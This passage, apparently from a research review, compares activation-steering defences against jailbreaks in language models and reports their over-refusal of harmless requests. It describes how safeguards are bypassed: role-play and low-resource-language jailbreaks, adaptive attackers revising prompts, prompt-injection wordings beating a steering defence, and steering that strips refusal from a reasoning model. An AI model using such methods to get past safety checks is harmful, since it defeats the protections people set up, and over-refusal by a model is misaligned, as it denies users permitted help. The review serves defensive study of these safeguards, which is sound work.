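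In a real model, harmless activations extend at least slightly in every direction. The researchers collect many harmless activations as the columns of a matrix H_b and find the eigenvectors of H_b H_bᵀ. Each eigenvector is a direction, and its eigenvalue measures how far the harmless activations extend along it. The researchers treat the smallest eigenvalues as zero and build P from the corresponding directions, so the push on harmless requests is only nearly zero. Including more directions in P leaves more room to detect harm but protects harmless requests less well.

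They then choose the second matrix, M, to minimise

‖M P H_m − R‖ + a‖M P‖

The columns of H_m are harmful activations, and every column of R is the refusal vector r. The first term measures how far the pushes are from r. The second term, weighted by a, keeps M small so that it does not overfit the examples. A formula gives the best M without a training loop.

For the test, the researchers applied seven kinds of jailbreak to 100 AdvBench requests. Each cell gives the result without steering, with the constant vector and with AlphaSteer:

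| Model | Jailbreaks resisted | XSTest questions answered | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% → 100% → 91.9% | 92.4% → 4.0% → 91.2% | 81% → 65% → 84% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.6% → 100% → 97.3% | 97.2% → 71.6% → 95.6% | 96% → 1% → 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.7% → 99.4% → 98.2% | 82.0% → 6.0% → 79.2% | 79% → 0% → 79% |

AlphaSteer kept most of the constant vector's protection while lowering XSTest scores by at most three points. Scores on harder mathematics and AlpacaEval stayed within about two points of the unsteered scores. Its weakest result was 63% on Llama against requests written in cipher, where unsteered Llama scored 0%.

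These results are not comparable with AdaSteer's, although the two papers share the three models and six of the seven attack types. Unsteered Qwen 2.5 7B resisted 92% of AIM attacks, a kind of role-play, in the AdaSteer paper and 25% in the AlphaSteer paper. The requests or the details of the test evidently differ enough to outweigh any gap between the two defences.

### Deciding at every token

CAST judges only the prompt, so it cannot respond if a reply turns harmful halfway through. Dynamically scaled activation steering, or DSAS, sets the strength separately for every token and layer. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, mix the original activation with the steered one, T(h):

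h′ = (1 − g(h))h + g(h)T(h)

g(h) = sigmoid(θ · h + b)

The gate g is a logistic probe like SCAV's, but trained to recognise unwanted text. If T adds a vector of length 4 and the probe outputs 0.1, the gated vector has length 0.4. T can be any steering method, so an operator can add this gate to an existing defence.

The researchers trained the probe on 32 examples of unwanted text and 32 neutral ones. A probe can easily separate such small groups by chance, so they first reduced each activation to five principal components.

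They tested DSAS on toxic language, so it has no results on jailbreaks or refusal. To compare methods fairly, they kept each one's perplexity on Wikipedia text within 5% of normal and its loss on a general-knowledge exam within 3%, then looked for the lowest toxicity. The table gives the share of toxic replies:

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
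| Constant vector | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Constant vector with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4% | 6.9% | 16.3% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |

Adding the gate improved on the constant vector in all three models, while AlphaSteer did worse than the constant vector in two. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues attribute this to the size of AlphaSteer's matrix, Δ. For activations with 4,096 entries, Δ contains nearly 17 million numbers per layer, while the probe needs 4,097. A few dozen examples cannot determine so many numbers reliably. The result matters for anyone with little data, but it is less relevant to AlphaSteer as a defence against jailbreaks, where lists of harmful and harmless requests are easy to find.

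The study's closest experiment to refusal uses bananas as a stand-in for forbidden content. The researchers used refusals as the target and had the model continue a story about a monkey that eats bananas. With DSAS, the printed examples move to other subjects, such as cheese or apples, and none is a refusal.

Toxicity may also suit a token-by-token gate unusually well, because toxic words are recognisable as they appear, while the harm in a request often depends on the whole request. If the probe is poor, its output stays around 0.5 and the gate steers every token at about half strength. The researchers consider this a safe fallback because the result is ordinary steering, but in a refusal defence ordinary steering causes the over-refusal.

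GAPS, a method from Fereidouni and colleagues, also selects which entries of the activation to change. It leaves an entry alone if its values do not reliably differ between wanted and unwanted text, or if its current value already looks more like wanted text. In Gemma 3 4B, 6.5% of replies were toxic without steering, 3.5% with DSAS, and 0.5% with DSAS and GAPS together, under a similar limit on damage to the model. These tests, too, covered toxicity, along with removing subjects such as football from text. The gain fits the earlier finding that a refusal vector keeps most of its effect when most of its entries are set to zero.

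### Steering what follows a refusal

A gate controls whether the model refuses, but a bare refusal is of little use to someone who has a legitimate need and worded the request badly. ALTSTEER (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is meant to make the model refuse and then suggest something constructive.

Its gate calculates the cosine between the prompt's last activation and the refusal vector at each layer, and averages the cosines over all layers. If the average is above zero, the system steers with two vectors whose strengths change as the reply grows:

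λ_ref(i) = λ_ref(0) × (1 − √(i/T))

λ_alt(i) = λ_alt(0) × (1 + √(i/T))

In this formula, i counts the tokens of the reply and T is the maximum, 512. By token 128, the strength of the refusal vector has fallen by half and that of the second vector has risen by half. The second vector comes from refusals of the same harmful requests in two styles, one that gives an explanation and a safe alternative, and one that gives neither. The researchers subtract its component along the refusal vector.

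On four sets of harmful requests, ALTSTEER raised the share of Llama 3.1 8B's replies that offered an alternative from 24.5% to 74.6%. But the share of those alternatives that contained something unsafe also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%. Multiplying these figures shows that the share of all harmful requests that drew an unsafe alternative rose from about 2% to about 13%. Qwen 2.5 7B already offered alternatives 89.8% of the time, and ALTSTEER changed little apart from a slight increase in unsafe ones.

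ALTSTEER did not make either model refuse noticeably more often. On the four sets, Llama's refusal rate stayed the same or fell by about one point. This is because the gate, like the adaptive mask in angular steering, acts only when the activation already leans towards refusal, so it would miss a jailbreak that suppresses the refusal signal. ALTSTEER is therefore better understood as a way to improve the refusals a model would give anyway.

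For the same reason, it did little harm elsewhere. Llama answered 93.6% of XSTest questions both with and without it, and its GSM8K accuracy fell from 74.6% to 74.3%.

### Steering selected features

Sparse autoencoders let an engineer adjust one feature at a time, which changes fewer things at once than an ordinary steering vector does. Earlier methods mostly strengthened features linked to refusal. In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that this is too weak when the model is already heading toward a harmful answer, so they also switch off the features that support that answer.

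If z is the strength of a feature, REINS sets its new strength to

- 0, if the feature supports the harmful reply
- z + b, if it is a refusal feature and the reply has only just begun
- z, otherwise.

To find the features to switch off, REINS has the unsteered model begin its answer, then estimates how much each feature contributed to that opening. This takes an extra run and a gradient calculation for each prompt, so REINS needs more compute than adding a vector. The refusal features are the same for all prompts and are more active in refusals than in either neutral or harmful answers.

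For the test, the researchers wrote 900 harmful requests disguised as parts of plausible tasks and paired each with a safe request in a similar setting. They revised the harmful requests until the target model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, answered about 90% of them harmfully. In the table, a collapsed reply is broken text, and side effects are unwanted changes to replies outside the safety target.

| Method | Harmful replies | Refusals | Collapsed replies | Side effects |
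|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 90.3% | 3.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Refusal-SAE, which strengthens refusal features | 65.0% | 2.3% | 19.0% | 6.2% |
| CorrSteer-A, which picks features by correlation | 43.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% | 16.6% |
| REINS | 26.3% | 63.7% | 2.7% | 26.4% |
| REINS with a gate | 26.7% | 62.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% |

Refusal-SAE produced slightly fewer refusals than no steering, and much of its apparent gain came from incoherent replies. Both parts of REINS mattered. Switching off harmful features alone led mostly to safe replies that were not refusals, while strengthening refusal features alone left many harmful replies.

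Despite its precise features, REINS without a gate changed more harmless replies than any other method in the table and cut accuracy on a general-knowledge exam from 50.0% to 45.4%. Adding the gate restored accuracy to 49.9%. The gate averages the features over the prompt and compares the result with the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts. The researchers set its threshold by fixing the share of harmless prompts on which it could open, then choosing the value that opened it on as many harmful prompts as possible.

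These results on disguised requests are promising, but the model still gave harmful replies to more than a quarter of them. The model is also small, has no chat training, and refused almost nothing before steering. A chat model that already refuses some requests could respond differently.

### A limit instead of a push

Activation capping changes an activation only if it leaves a normal range. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies it to a direction that separates a chat model's usual manner from the characters it can play. To find this assistant axis, the researchers subtracted the average activation during full role-play from the average during ordinary answers. They then set a minimum, τ, for the projection on that axis, v:

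h′ = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Suppose v is (0, 1, 0) and τ is 4. The activation (2, 3, 6) is 1 below τ along v, so it becomes (2, 4, 6), while (2, 5, 6) stays the same. Like SCAV's formula, this sets a floor, but at a level that is normal for an assistant, so ordinary answers should need little correction.

The researchers chose τ using 912,000 recorded replies. The best setting was the 25th percentile, which they say is close to the average for ordinary assistant replies. They capped a band of eight layers in Qwen 3 32B and sixteen in Llama 3.3 70B because capping one layer had little effect.

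They tested capping on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that tell the model to play a character who would comply. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of instruction-following, knowledge, arithmetic and emotional understanding. They chose the layers and threshold using these same tests, so the 60% figure is probably somewhat optimistic. Such jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time on the unsteered models, so a cut of that size would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of them working.

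Capping did not always produce a refusal. In one long conversation, Qwen kept playing an information broker but pointed the user towards legal options or declined. This could make capping gentler on harmless users than a refusal vector. But none of the four ability tests contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the study does not measure over-refusal. There is also little reason to expect capping to protect against jailbreaks that don't change the model's character, such as requests in code.

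The normal range also depends on the language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured ordinary replies from Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages. Only the English average lay above the English threshold. In the other 30 languages, the cap would alter the model's normal behaviour, most of all in languages with little text online. The axis also changes, and its cosine with the English axis ranges from 0.91 for Spanish down to 0.38 for Swahili. They did not test capping in these languages, so its effect on replies is unknown. An operator would need a separate threshold for each language, and perhaps a separate axis.

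### When the gate is wrong

When requests are unfamiliar, some gates open for harmless ones and others stay shut for harmful ones. Kwon and colleagues compared three gates on harmful requests and maths problems from datasets not used to build them. CAST's gate opened for many of the maths problems. Latent Guard, which compares a request's activations with typical harmful and harmless ones, stayed shut for many harmful requests. ALTSTEER's gate made fewer errors of both kinds, though its designers ran the comparison.

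Even a good gate involves a trade between the two errors. In the same paper, the researchers tried three versions of ALTSTEER's gate on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that open the gate, and precision is the share of openings that are for harmful inputs:

| Gate | Llama recall | Llama precision | Qwen recall | Qwen precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all layers | 76.5% | 95.9% | 80.6% | 98.9% |
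| Last layer only | 88.8% | 86.6% | 85.4% | 96.8% |
| The steered layer only | 90.4% | 74.3% | 100% | 39.4% |

The last gate in the table is useless on Qwen because it opens for nearly every input. The researchers chose the average over all layers, accepting more misses to get fewer false alarms.

The gate's precision of 95.9% depends on how common harmful requests were in the test. The reported figures imply that about 39% of the test inputs were harmful, and that the gate opened for about 2% of the harmless ones. If only one request in 100 were harmful, the same gate would open for about 29 of every 1,000 requests, about 21 of them harmless, and its precision would fall to about 27%.

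False alarms affect people who have done nothing wrong and may not know how to rephrase their request. Attackers can exploit misses by rewording a harmful request until the gate fails to detect it. If each rewording had an independent 23.5% chance of not triggering the Llama gate, an attacker who tried three would get past it at least once 55% of the time. The model may still refuse these requests without steering. But successful jailbreaks are the cases where it doesn't, so a gate's recall on ordinary harmful requests can overstate how much protection it adds.

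## Do steering defences hold up in independent tests?

The designers of AdaSteer, AlphaSteer and CAST chose the requests used to test them. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested all three and a constant refusal vector on a new set of requests, and included no method of its own. The defences still blocked most harmful requests, but on some models they refused many more harmless ones than their designers had reported.

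### Repairing known failures

PatchBench starts from harmful requests that a particular model has answered. The researchers put 15,314 prompts from public jailbreak collections to eight open-weight models, filtered the replies with a classifier called WildGuard and ranked them by harmfulness. They then read the top 200 for each model and kept 50.

For each of these failures, a language model wrote 29 similar prompts. Nineteen ask for the same harmful thing in other words, with spelling mistakes, or in French or Spanish. Five keep the original prompt's structure but ask for something harmless, and five use its harmful words in a harmless question. A precise defence would refuse the original and its 19 variants and answer the other ten.

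The first figure in each cell is the share of harmful prompts refused, and the second is the share of harmless prompts answered:

| Model | No defence | Constant vector | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 40.1% / 98.6% | 95.6% / 66.8% | 82.5% / 82.4% | 87.9% / 84.4% | 92.5% / 94.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2% / 99.2% | 89.9% / 63.2% | 67.5% / 91.4% | 77.2% / 96.0% | 73.2% / 95.8% |
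| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% / 97.1% | 88.4% / 47.8% | 81.5% / 70.8% | 88.5% / 65.3% | 87.7% / 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% / 98.8% | 87.1% / 28.4% | 58.5% / 76.8% | 87.6% / 86.7% | 65.8% / 94.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 18.0% / 98.6% | 62.5% / 94.5% | 44.6% / 94.6% | 73.6% / 84.2% | 79.7% / 74.8% |

The four smaller models answered more harmless prompts with each of the three selective methods than with the constant vector. No method was best on every model. AlphaSteer worked very well on Qwen, but it made Llama 3.1 refuse about a quarter of the harmless prompts. Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, refused the most harmful and harmless prompts with AlphaSteer. The constant vector did little harm on that model, perhaps because the researchers tuned it to a milder strength.

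On Llama 3.1, AlphaSteer's false alarms were mostly harmless prompts that shared a harmful request's structure, and seldom ones that shared its words. AdaSteer often refused prompts that shared the words too. AlphaSteer's errors fit its design, since it protects only requests that resemble its harmless sample. A harmless question in a jailbreak's unusual format may not resemble anything in that sample.

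With CAST on Llama 3.1, this damage did not show up on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. The model's score fell by 0.07 points, while the share of harmless prompts it answered fell by 26 points. AlphaSteer, however, lowered the MMLU scores of Mistral and Gemma by about ten points each, and AdaSteer lowered Mistral's by nearly twelve.

Canesse and colleagues trained and tuned the defences on prompts of the same kinds as those in the test, though not the same prompts, so an unfamiliar kind of jailbreak could be harder to stop than those tested. But the harmless prompts in the test deliberately resemble harmful ones, so a model that refuses a quarter of them would refuse a far smaller share of ordinary requests.

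The scoring looks sound. WildGuard agreed with human labels on 92.6% of a sample of 202 replies, and it missed refusals somewhat more often than it wrongly labelled other replies as refusals. The ranking of the methods by average score stayed the same when GPT-4o wrote the similar prompts instead.

### How far the designers' figures hold

Llama 3.1 8B is the only model tested in all three of the AdaSteer, AlphaSteer and PatchBench papers. The AdaSteer and AlphaSteer papers each report that their method resisted 91.9% of jailbreaks on this model. In PatchBench, the model refused 88.5% of the harmful prompts with AdaSteer and 87.7% with AlphaSteer, so the protection held up on a different set of requests.

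The low over-refusal reported for AdaSteer and AlphaSteer did not hold up in PatchBench. AdaSteer reports that the model answered 97.9% of harmless requests, compared with 65.3% in PatchBench. AlphaSteer reports 91.2%, compared with 73.8%. PatchBench is not a strict replication, because it used different harmless requests and Canesse and colleagues rebuilt each method in their own pipeline. Their choice of layers and steering strengths may explain some of the gap.

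AlphaSteer's designers also found that it left the models' abilities almost intact. This roughly held for Llama 3.1, which lost 2.5 points on MMLU. The ten-point losses were on Mistral and Gemma 3, which the designers had not tested.

PatchBench tested CAST on none of the models that CAST's designers had used. The designers reported refusal rates of 2% to 7% on everyday harmless instructions, while PatchBench found 5% to 29% on harder harmless ones. Sheng and colleagues, who designed AlphaSteer, had found that CAST left three models unable to solve maths problems. In PatchBench, CAST lowered MMLU scores by at most 3.4 points. MMLU is not mainly about maths, but the contrast is another reason to distrust the results researchers report for a rival's method.

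*TERM* (2026), which introduces a competing defence, reports AlphaSteer's over-refusal on XSTest as 8.8%, 4.4% and 20.8% for three models. These figures are exactly 100% minus the 91.2%, 95.6% and 79.2% that AlphaSteer's designers reported, so they were probably taken from the published results and are not evidence that anyone reproduced them.

### Steering against a written instruction

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods with a baseline of instructing the model to behave differently, using Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The task was to bring a given concept into every reply, with up to 500 concepts. The study did not target refusal. Its methods include the difference in means, a probe's direction, spherical steering and a version of representation engineering, but not AdaSteer, AlphaSteer, CAST, SCAV or angular steering.

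The researchers scored how clearly the concept appeared, from 0 to 2, and averaged eleven measures of side effects, covering fluency, relevance, exam scores, social bias, truthfulness, jailbreaks and false refusals. On both models, no steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the written instruction without causing more side effects.

The difference in means did poorly. In one test on the smaller model, it raised the concept score by 0.31 but lowered relevance by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26, all on the same two-point scale. The instruction raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11 and fluency by 0.01. The strongest steering method, A-PSR, uses a trained direction and varies the steering strength by token. On the larger model, it raised the concept score by 1.30, while the side-effect measures worsened by an average of 12% of their range.

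The result could depend on how much weight each side effect gets, so the researchers tried a million random weightings. In over 99.8% of them, no method beat the instruction on both effect and side effects. When the weightings concentrated on a few measures, the figure fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. Most steering methods acted at a single layer, which may have suited some better than others.

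For refusal, the matching baseline would be a system prompt instructing the model to refuse harmful requests, but PatchBench does not include this comparison. Such a prompt can be effective, since Llama 2's default one restored many refusals even after Arditi and colleagues had removed the refusal direction. Steering might still have an advantage against jailbreaks, because it does not rely on a written instruction that a user can argue against.

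### Models that reason before they answer

Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they reply, so steering can affect both the reasoning and the answer. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated these two effects in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. They took 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests that the model normally refused and used a difference in means to steer it away from refusal.

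| Steering | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Direction from the end of the request | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Direction from the end of the reasoning | Original, kept fixed | 43% |
| Direction from the end of the request | Removed | 70% |
| Direction from the end of the request | Written anew under steering | 94% |
| None | Written earlier under steering | 48% |

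When the original reasoning was left in place, steering failed more than half the time. Steering worked better once that reasoning was removed, so the reasoning had apparently helped keep the model refusing. When the model could generate new reasoning under steering, it answered nearly everything. The new reasoning still had about half of this effect after the researchers switched steering off (last row).

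These experiments measured the removal of refusal in one model, and the researchers did not test which reasoning steps mattered. For a defence, the timing of steering probably matters. Steering that begins before the reasoning could lead the model to reason towards a refusal, which would then support a refusal in the answer. If steering begins only with the answer, it would have to overcome whatever the model had already written. A gate that checks only the prompt would also miss cases where the model's own reasoning leads it to comply.

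Refusals are also harder to count in reasoning models. In 50 replies that the researchers labelled by hand, searching for stock phrases found only 36% of the refusals, while a Llama Guard classifier found 84%.

### Other languages

Most of the prompts behind these steering directions are in English. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) studied how refusal changes across 18 languages, which they sorted into four tiers by the amount of available training text. They translated 385 harmful AdvBench requests, each paired with a harmless request of similar length and structure, and tested three unsteered models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

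In Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate for plain translations rose from about 8% in the best-resourced languages to over 70% in the two lower tiers. In the lowest tier, it was almost 80% for Llama, about 55% for Qwen 2.5 7B and about 35% for Aya Expanse 8B. These figures may be too high, because any coherent reply that WildGuard did not classify as a refusal counted as a success. A stricter judge can lower such figures substantially, as it did in the earlier test with rarely used languages.

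The activations are a stronger reason for concern. Probes could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests in all but the lowest tier, even in languages where the model often failed to refuse. The model seems to represent the harm, but too little of that signal lies along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. For Yoruba and Zulu, probe accuracy was close to chance in late layers.

Ifebi and colleagues also measured the gap between harmful and harmless requests along the main refusal direction. In Llama the gap was 2.8 in English and averaged 0.75 in the other languages, while in Qwen it was 9.7 in English and averaged 5.3 in the others. For the lowest tier of languages, the gap was near zero in all three models. Further directions at right angles to the main one separated the two kinds of request in English but did little or nothing in other languages, and sometimes reversed their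 order.

A gate could therefore miss harmful requests in other languages. Suppose an English-speaking team sets a threshold for Llama halfway between the harmless and harmful averages, 1.4 above the harmless one. If harmless requests in other languages sit at the same level as in English, the average harmful one reaches only 0.75 and does not open the gate. This is an inference from the geometry, because Ifebi and colleagues did not test any steering defence. A lower threshold for each language might help in the middle tiers but could not help where the gap is near zero.

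Steering may still produce the intended behaviour when the language changes, but with a greater loss of text quality. Yang, Jiang and colleagues tested steering on the smaller Gemma model with prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Most methods introduced the concept about as well as in English, but for 11 of 13 methods, including the written instruction, the replies were less relevant to the question. With the difference in means, the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58.

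### What an attacker can reach

Steering protects a model only while an operator applies it, so it cannot secure an open-weight model against people who download it and run it without the defence. Defences trained into the weights can also fail when an attacker has the weights. Chen, Dong and Xie (2026), in *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking*, got harmful answers from 12 models that other researchers had hardened against jailbreaks.

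A steering defence could hold against users of an online service, who see only text, but they can still learn from each refusal and try again. The tests of AdaSteer and AlphaSteer, like PatchBench, used fixed sets of jailbreaks, so they do not measure how well the defences resist an attacker who keeps adapting.

Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than fixed jailbreaks. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compared fixed jailbreaks with an attacking model trained separately against each target. The attacker revised its prompts based on the target's replies and had 40 attempts at each harmful request. With no added defence on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, 12.2% of the fixed jailbreaks worked, while the adaptive attacker succeeded on 94% of requests.

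The closest adaptive test of steering itself comes from *CounterSteer* (2026), which tests its own steering defence against prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in a document or web page. The defence kept attackers from making the model use the wrong tool. But when the attacker tried up to 48 wordings to alter the details of a legitimate action, the attack succeeded in 13 of 18 cases. The most successful wordings differed in style from the examples used to find the steering direction. A refusal direction could have the same weakness, since it also comes from a limited set of examples.

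Steering for another purpose can also weaken a model's defences against users who see only text. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that vectors meant to make a model comply more with harmless requests, or write in the JSON data format, raised the risk of jailbreaks. An operator who combines several vectors would need to retest the refusal defence with all of them applied.

### A defence trained into the model

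Shah and colleagues tested activation consistency training, or ACT, which uses activations to guide training and leaves nothing to add when the model runs. Irpan and colleagues at Google had introduced it in 2025 for models that do not reason at length. Each training example pairs a plainly worded harmful request with a jailbreak that asks for the same thing. Training then reduces

loss = Σ ‖h_trained(jailbreak) − h_original(plain request)‖²

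The sum runs over all layers and the last few tokens before the model starts to reason, which are the same for both prompts. The jailbreak should therefore leave the model in the same state as the plain request, which the model normally refuses. ACT needs no refusal direction, gate or coefficient, but it does need pairs of prompts. The researchers used about 100 pairs for each model, along with 100 harmless prompts to limit the damage.

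They compared it with a version that trains on the model's written output instead. In the table, arrows show the change from no added defence to ACT:

| Model | Fixed jailbreaks that succeed | Requests the adaptive attacker breaks | Same attacker, output training | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% → 4.5% | 94% → 1% | 1% | 83.1% → 75.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 30% | 80.3% → 75.0% |
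| Qwen3 1.7B | 63.2% → 2.4% | 100% → 14% | 36% | 60.9% → 57.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 73.5% → 11.2% | 88% → 33% | 57% | 69.6% → 66.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% → 1.0% | 97% → 0% | 15% | 75.9% → 70.1% |

ACT blocked nearly all of the adaptive attacker's requests on three of the five models, but Gemma still complied with a third of them. ACT also lowered MMLU scores by 3 to 8 points. PatchBench suggests that tests like MMLU can miss refusals of harmless requests, so the harm to users could be greater than the drop in scores indicates.

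The researchers also replaced each defended model's chain of thought with reasoning from the undefended model in favour of complying. Every model defended with ACT still refused at least 98% of the jailbreaks, while models defended with output training often failed to refuse. With ACT, the decision to refuse seems to form before the reasoning begins.

The defence has a weaker record against prompt injection. In one benchmark on Qwen3 8B, fixed injections succeeded 0.7% of the time, but an adaptive attacker with eight attempts succeeded in 59.3% of cases.

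Nobody has tested ACT and a steering defence against the same attacks, so these results do not prove that training is better. They do set a standard for steering defences, because ACT has been tested against attackers who adapt. Like steering, ACT may fail against someone who has the model's weights, and Shah and colleagues did not test attacks that use the weights.

Their work also produced some of the best evidence for steering in reasoning models. They averaged the difference between the ACT model's activations and the original model's, then added this direction to the activations of the original Qwen3 8B. At moderate strengths, the model refused many more jailbreaks and hardly any harmless prompts. At the strength where it refused almost all jailbreaks, it also refused about 21% of harmless prompts. The effect was clear in both Qwen3 models but only partial in the other three.

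### Use in products and the models tested

None of these studies describes a developer using refusal steering in a public product. This is only weak evidence about what companies do, because they often keep the details of their safeguards private. The published results come from research set-ups with open-weight models.

Most of those models are small and no longer new. The best-known AdaSteer and AlphaSteer results come from versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all from 2024. The reasoning model in the chain-of-thought study is from January 2025. The ACT experiments include more recent models, but the largest has about 20 billion parameters. Llama 4 Scout, in PatchBench, is much larger but dates from April 2025.
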